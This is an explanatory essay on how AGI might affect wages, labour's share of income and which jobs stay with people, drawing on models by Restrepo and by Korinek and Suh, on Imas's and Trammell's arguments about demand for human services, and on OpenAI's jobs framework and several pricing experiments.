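Once machines do some of every essential task, employers can always use a machine instead of hiring. If a machine needs 30 units of compute to do what a worker does in an hour, the worker saves the employer 30 units an hour, so the hourly wage cannot exceed the cost of those units. Restrepo shows that workers in essential tasks earn exactly the cost of the compute they save. People in work left to humans earn less, because machines would replace them if they cost more than the compute.

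If machines could do every task, pay would depend on how hard a job is for machines rather than for people. If machines need ten times as much compute to do an hour of a plumber's repairs in an old house as an hour of a lawyer's contract review, the plumber would earn ten times as much per hour, unless lawyers could retrain as plumbers.

The same reasoning limits labour's share of national income. If one unit of compute could do all the work that people do, workers in effect count as one unit in a larger total of compute, and they earn at most that fraction of income.

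| Compute in machines | Total, with people's work counted as 1 | Highest possible labour share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% |
| 9 | 10 | 10% |
| 99 | 100 | 1% |

If a unit of compute keeps the same value, workers earn the same amount from the first row to the last, while the economy becomes fifty times as large. Restrepo concludes that labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, with almost all income going to the owners of compute.

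Computers could take a long time to match the combined capacity of human brains. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain does between 10<sup>16</sup> and 10<sup>18</sup> calculations a second, and that all the world's computers together can do about 10<sup>21</sup>. Even at the lower figure, eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times the capacity of the computers. The world's computing capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace it would need about 45 years to catch up. But nobody knows how many calculations a machine would need to do the same work as a brain. If it needed only a thousandth as many, catching up would take about 17 years.

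In *Discussion*, a response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that compute will keep growing so easily. Annual performance gains in standard processors fell from 52 per cent in 1994–2003 to 4 per cent in 2015–2018. The specialised chips used for AI have kept improving for longer, but they are subject to the same physical limits. Thompson and colleagues also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do. It found that for many of these tasks, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

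The ceiling on wages can also rise in a second version of the model, where AI does scientific research as well and new technology makes each unit of compute more productive. The extra economic growth depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. If compute grows by 10 per cent a year and technology improves by 5 per cent, Restrepo's equations give output growth of 15 per cent a year and wage growth of 5 per cent. Wages would double about every 14 years even as labour's share of income shrank towards zero. This supports part of Smith's hope, because workers gain as compute becomes more valuable, though much less than its owners do.

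### Whether the average worker gains

Restrepo also claims that workers as a group would earn more after AGI than before it, even without new technology. To prove this, he imagines sending some of them to live without AI.

1. Take a small group of workers with the same mix of skills as the whole workforce. Put them in a zone with no AGI, where they work as people did before.
2. They produce as much per person as before, because the model assumes that a small economy is as productive as a large one.
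3. The rest of the economy loses what these workers were adding, which in a competitive market equals their pay.
4. If their pay were lower than what they could produce in the zone, moving them would raise total output. A competitive economy would already have moved them.
5. So on average, workers must earn at least as much as they did before AGI.

The claim is about the average wage. Suppose half the workforce earned $100,000 before AGI and the other half $30,000, an average of $65,000. If everyone then earned $70,000, the average would rise by about 8 per cent, but the better-paid half would lose 30 per cent.

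The argument also depends on the people in the zone having land, energy and materials. Restrepo accepts that it fails if they have to compete with the AGI economy for these, though he expects AGI to increase the supply of many of them. He adds that total income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that helps only workers who own some of those resources. Benzell and Fradkin raise the same problem in a podcast discussion, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Seth Benzell, an economist at Chapman University, imagines AI using up the wood before people can make tools from it. He also says investors may stop paying for equipment that makes people productive because robots earn a better return. The people in Restrepo's zone would then have worse tools than their grandparents had.

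Benzell estimates about a 70 per cent chance that average real wages will be higher a hundred years after AGI than they are today, and Andrey Fradkin's estimate was nearer 80. Both economists expect labour's share of income to fall a long way but doubt that it will drop below 1 per cent within a century.

Thompson and colleagues object that Restrepo's proof compares AGI with an economy that has no automation, whereas today's economy is already partly automated. Workers could be better off than in a world without machines and still be worse off than they are now. The owners of AGI firms might also gain enough political power that workers no longer receive what they add to output, as step 3 assumes they do.

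### When the last tasks go

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) presents an earlier model that shows how large the gap between those two starting points could be. The model breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do each one. As computing improves, machines can do harder tasks.

Suppose there are 100 tasks and ten machines for every worker, and a machine does as much as a person in any task it can do. If machines can do 80 of the tasks, each of those gets an eighth of a machine per worker. The other 20 tasks get only a twentieth of a worker each, so human labour is scarce and well paid. If machines can do 95 tasks, only five still need people, and there are more than enough workers for them. Some workers move back to tasks that machines can also do, where they earn only what it costs to use a machine, and that becomes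 the wage for everyone.

The next table applies the formula from one of Korinek and Suh's examples, in which there are ten machines per worker and firms find it very hard to substitute one task for another. It sets output and wages without automation at 1.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
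| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1 |

Wages never fall below their level in a world without machines, as Restrepo claims, but they do fall by 85 per cent from their peak, as Thompson and colleagues fear. Most of the fall happens while output is still rising, as the share of tasks done by machines grows from about five-sixths to nine-tenths. Steady or growing wages early in automation are therefore poor evidence about what happens near the end.

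The table keeps the number of machines fixed. When investors build more, wages recover, as in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and investment, and its outcome depends on whether the difficulty of human tasks has an upper limit.

If there is no limit, some tasks always remain for people, and wages can grow for ever if automation is not too fast. With the values used in the simulations, wages grow fastest when machines take over 9 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. Above 18 per cent, investors cannot build machines quickly enough, and wages fall to what a machine earns. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it, and wages collapse however much people save and invest.

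| Scenario | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks a year, with no upper limit | They grow by about 2% a year, roughly in line with output |
| Machines can do everything within 20 years | They rise a little, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| A burst of automation, then slow progress on a long tail of hard tasks | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

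Korinek and Suh argue that the human brain has finite computing power, so there should be a limit to how much any human task requires. An optimist who accepts that AGI will arrive has to accept this limit too. In the scenario without a limit, wages keep rising because there are always some tasks that machines cannot do, so AGI never fully arrives.

Korinek and Suh's account of new jobs is also less hopeful than Acemoglu and Restrepo's. Writing instructions for AI systems was a new job a few years ago, but Korinek and Suh break it down into deciding what one wants, drafting, reading and judging the result, all of which people had always done. If new occupations only combine old mental functions in new ways, AI that has learned all of those functions can do a new occupation as soon as it appears. This is the strongest form of the pessimists' argument, but it assumes that combining the functions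 is not itself a hard task.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a fixed resource, such as minerals, that accounts for a tenth of output, wages peak after about ten years even in the slow scenario without a limit. But automated research can raise wages again after they collapse, because it speeds up progress. Korinek and Suh did not model the two effects together.

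A government could also slow automation down. In the 20-year scenario, holding it back from year 14 keeps wages growing instead of collapsing. The country loses little output at first, but eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had. The government might do better to let the machines work and share out the income.

### Jobs, wages and skilled jobs

As in Esposito and Zhang's simulation, wages adjust in both models, so neither contains unemployment. But if a worker saves an employer $4 of compute an hour and costs $6 an hour to supervise and insure, nobody will offer the job at any wage. So AGI would not by itself end paid work, but it could cause mass unemployment if wages fell far enough. Leontief proposed shorter hours, with government payments rather than higher hourly pay to make up for the lost wages.

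Wages could rise if automated research makes compute much more productive and land and energy stay cheap. They could also fall far below today's level, because much of today's pay reflects the scarcity of people who can do what machines cannot. Either way, labour's share of income would probably shrink, so people's living standards would depend increasingly on what they own or what governments pay them.

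In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where workers differ in skill, those who can still do harder tasks than machines earn more and more, but there are fewer of them each year. When machines catch up with a worker, that worker loses the extra pay for training, so those with the most training lose the most. Restrepo finds the same when better algorithms, rather than more compute, determine the pace of automation. People in the last tasks that machines cannot do may earn large premiums, which vanish suddenly when a new system arrives.

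Smith worries that a skilled job such as doctor could go to machines and then return to people a decade later, once compute had more valuable uses. By then, he writes, medical schools would have withered, and few people would be ready to take the job back.

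## Work kept for people by preference, law or responsibility

Doctors might also keep their jobs, whatever the price of compute, because patients want a person, the law demands one, or a hospital needs somebody to check the machines and answer for their mistakes. These reasons matter most if the pessimists are right about what AI can learn, because preference, law and responsibility could keep people in work that a machine does better and more cheaply.

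### Customers who want a person

Machines can easily make coffee, and for some years Starbucks cut staff and automated its cafés to improve its thin margins. It then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per café. Its chief executive said handwritten notes on cups and better seats had led more customers to stay.

The economist Alex Imas opens an April 2026 essay with this case. The argument of Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, has four steps.

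1. AI makes standard goods cheap, so people become richer.
2. Richer people spend a larger share of their money on things whose value depends on the person providing them, such as teaching, therapy or live music.
3. Replacing that person with a machine would destroy part of the value.
4. Spending and jobs therefore move into this "relational sector", as they once moved from farms to factories.

The second step has some support. Imas cites research that attributes more than 75 per cent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services to rising incomes. The richest fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth in total, and the ratio is higher for eating out, entertainment and education. Imas accepts that labour's share of income may still fall. He has a stake in the subject, as Google DeepMind had just made him its "Director of AGI Economics", according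 to The Irish Times' *Will AI turn us all into hipsters and artisans* (2026).

Even a mild taste for human services could in principle be enough. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), the economist Philip Trammell imagines people whose satisfaction is

10(1 − e<sup>−*K*</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−*L*</sup>)

where *K* is the amount of machine-made goods each person gets and *L* is the amount of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. If *L* stays at 1 and prices reflect how much people value one more unit, the share of spending on human services rises as machines produce more.

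| Machine-made goods per person | Share of spending on human services |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

People tire of machine-made goods as these become plentiful, while the supply of human services stays the same.

Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero. Land and newly invented goods may also stay scarce, and people may never tire of some things machines provide, such as extra years of life. Human services also take up customers' time, which they can spend in better ways as machine-made entertainment improves. Trammell thinks many passengers already prefer a driverless Waymo taxi to an Uber. In a comment on Imas's essay, he adds that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human-made goods since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet they spend almost nothing on human performers, presumably because inventors kept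 giving them other things to buy.

### What people pay for

Experiments with real money have had mixed results. In *Creative destruction* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), people improved simple computer games by sending three rounds of instructions to an AI coding agent. An AI working alone wrote a single instruction to the same agent and could not test the result. Other participants then said how much they would pay, up to a dollar, to play each game instead of the basic version. They offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for the people's. Professional designers and content creators did better than amateurs but worse than the AI.

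Telling buyers who had designed each game made no clear difference. The AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know and 6.0 cents when they did. But buyers played for about a minute and never met the designer, and the human games were labelled as made by a person working with an AI, so nobody could choose a game that a person had made alone. That may matter, because in experiments reported in *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people marked down art labelled as AI-made even when the AI had only helped a human artist.

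People's stated opinions of AI-made work can also differ from what they pay for it. For *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson ran a story-reading experiment with 654 people. According to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), those who knew that AI had written the story found it less authentic and evocative, but they paid as much as the others to read to the end. Of all participants, 40 per cent had said they would pay less for AI-generated work.

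Two other experiments found that buyers do care who made something. Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement (2026), in *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI*, report that listeners rated AI-generated songs above human ones but would pay less for them once they knew AI had made them. This effect appeared mainly among pop listeners. Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints, and found that being one of a kind raised the value of a human-made print by 44 per cent and of an AI-generated one by 21 per cent.

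The preference for human-made products therefore seems real but modest, and buyers often choose a better product instead. These experiments are weaker evidence about services such as nursing, where the customer spends hours with the worker.

### The therapist and the sick child

Restrepo argues that enough computing power can make up for any lack of a human touch, writing that "quantity has a quality all its own". He asks whether a patient would still insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse superior AI treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch.

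A survey by Simon Friis and James Riley, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, comes close to testing the therapist example. They asked 2,357 American adults whether they supported automating a sample of 940 occupations, first with today's AI and then with an imagined AI that did the job better and for less. The share of occupations that people supported automating rose from 30 to 58 per cent, as Restrepo would expect, but they still rejected automation for therapists, childcare workers and clergy.

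The survey measured what people approve of, though, and the story experiment suggests that they may not pay accordingly. Someone who disapproves of AI therapists might still use one at three in the morning, when no human therapist is available.

The example of the sick child supports Restrepo's argument better for diagnosis than for care. Almost any parent would choose the better treatment, but a hospital could use AI to select the drugs and still have a nurse comfort the child. The argument is weakest where the person is part of what the customer is buying. More compute can't make a machine's concert a human performance, although audiences may come to prefer the machine's. Restrepo himself expects that live performance and hospitality may stay with people.

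This affects his ceiling on wages, which is the cost of the compute that would do the same work. If customers will not accept a machine as a substitute, the ceiling does not apply, and pay depends on what those customers are willing to pay.

### Jobs that the law reserves for people

Court reporters, who make the official record of legal proceedings, are among the workers most exposed to AI. But Richmond (2026) points out in *The AI jobs transition framework* that in most jurisdictions a person must still certify each transcript. This legal requirement does not depend on customers' preferences or on how good the machine is.

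A legal requirement for a person to do the work may protect very few jobs, however. If AI produces the transcripts and court reporters only check and certify them, each reporter can handle many more, but courts will not hold many more hearings, so they will need fewer reporters. Richmond concedes that lawyers, too, may remain legally necessary while their number falls.

Governments can also change laws that reserve work for people. Taxis used to require a licensed driver, but regulators now let Waymo carry passengers without one. A company can take legal responsibility for many machines, so accountability does not always require a person for each.

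Richmond's report, which OpenAI published in April 2026, sorts 921 occupations, covering about 148 million American jobs, partly by whether they need a person. It counts an occupation as needing one if the work is physical, requires a licence or carries legal responsibility, or provides a service that depends on trust or human connection. It also considers how much of the work AI could do and whether lower prices would raise demand enough to keep people employed. The table takes its examples from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026).

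| Group | Share of jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Higher automation risk | 18% | Data-entry clerks, telemarketers, proofreaders |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants, teachers |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, mental-health counsellors, financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, plumbers, roofers |

OpenAI sells AI and benefits if governments expect most jobs to survive it. The method also relies on the company's own model, GPT-5.4, to classify which occupations need a person and estimate how demand responds to price. Richmond calls the demand figures rough and says the groups are not forecasts of job losses.

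The sorting of some jobs looks unstable. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) named software developers among the jobs that could grow, but nine days later OpenAI's own summary listed them among those likely to reorganise. The groups also don't match the changes in unemployment so far. Between early 2024 and early 2026, unemployment rose by 0.3 percentage points in each of the three more exposed groups and by 0.6 points in the group expected to change least.

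The framework is also weak evidence that people will keep work that machines can do. Most jobs in the largest group are in it because AI cannot yet do physical work such as wiring a house or mending a roof. Better robots could do that work even if the law and customers' tastes stayed the same.

### Supervising the machines

The argument for human supervisors is that AI makes mistakes, so somebody must set its goals, check its work and take responsibility for the result. Software developers already do this when they review code that AI has written. METR's tests suggest that human supervisors are still needed in research, since METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

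But a supervisor improves the result only while they know something the machine does not. In the game experiment, people directing an AI did worse than the AI alone, although they could play each version and ask for changes. Their games improved after they watched the AI design one, but were still less valuable than the AI's. The task took minutes and most participants were not programmers, so the experiment is weak evidence about an engineer who knows a company's systems well.

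The designers also overrated themselves. Before seeing the AI's ideas, amateurs expected their own games to sell for 9 cents more than the AI's, and professionals expected theirs to sell for 17 cents more. If supervisors in other fields make the same mistake, they will see little reason to retrain before their employers discover that AI does better alone.

Supervising AI may employ few people even where it remains useful, because one person can check the work of many machines. As AI becomes more reliable, firms can also check a smaller sample of its work. Imas, who is optimistic about human work in general, describes monitoring AI and writing its instructions as "transitional roles".

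### How many jobs, and how skilled

Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services employ nearly 50 million Americans, almost a third of all jobs. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the wider category of care and service work to grow if AI advances very fast. So work with a strong human element could be plentiful. But much of it is not skilled, and the most skilled kinds often employ the fewest people.

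| Work | Number of jobs | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Care and hospitality | Tens of millions | High for nurses and therapists, but most healthcare support jobs are easy to enter and poorly paid |
| Teaching | Several million | Usually a degree and a licence |
| Performance | Few | Years of practice |
| Supervising AI | No reliable count | High at present, though possibly not for long |

Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American national income. Wages in the sector are less than 0.6 per cent of national income, or about 1 per cent of everything American workers earn. Even fivefold growth in spending on performance would create jobs for only a small part of a displaced workforce, and audiences tend to concentrate on a few stars.

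### Pay if many people move in

Suppose AI displaced 10 million office workers and all of them looked for work in Imas's relational sector. To hire them all, the sector would have to employ a fifth more people. If customers were no richer and wages were the only cost, pay would have to fall until customers bought a fifth more services. For a price elasticity of demand *e*, pay would be multiplied by 1.2<sup>−1/*e*</sup>. The table uses Richmond's estimates of *e*.

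| Occupation | Elasticity | Change in pay |
|---|---|---|
| Home health aides | 0.8 | −20% |
| Childcare workers | 0.7 | −23% |
| Teachers | 0.3 to 0.45 | −33% to −46% |

There would be more home health aides, but their total earnings would fall by about 4.5 per cent. The estimates for teachers are especially doubtful. Richmond cites a study of Wisconsin teachers that found an elasticity of 0.72, which would imply a fall of only 22 per cent.

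Pay need not fall if, as Imas expects, AI makes customers richer and they want a fifth more care and teaching at today's prices. Licences would also protect the pay of nurses and teachers by keeping out displaced workers who had not retrained. But more of those workers would then compete for jobs as aides and waiters, pushing pay in those jobs down further.

Customers also need an income to pay for this work. In *Who Pays for What Remains?*, the computer scientist Vishnoi objects that teachers, musicians and carers cannot support one another indefinitely if most income goes to the owners of machines. Some of that income would have to reach these workers or their customers. The owners could spend it on human services, or governments could tax it and hire more teachers and carers, as they already do with other tax revenue.
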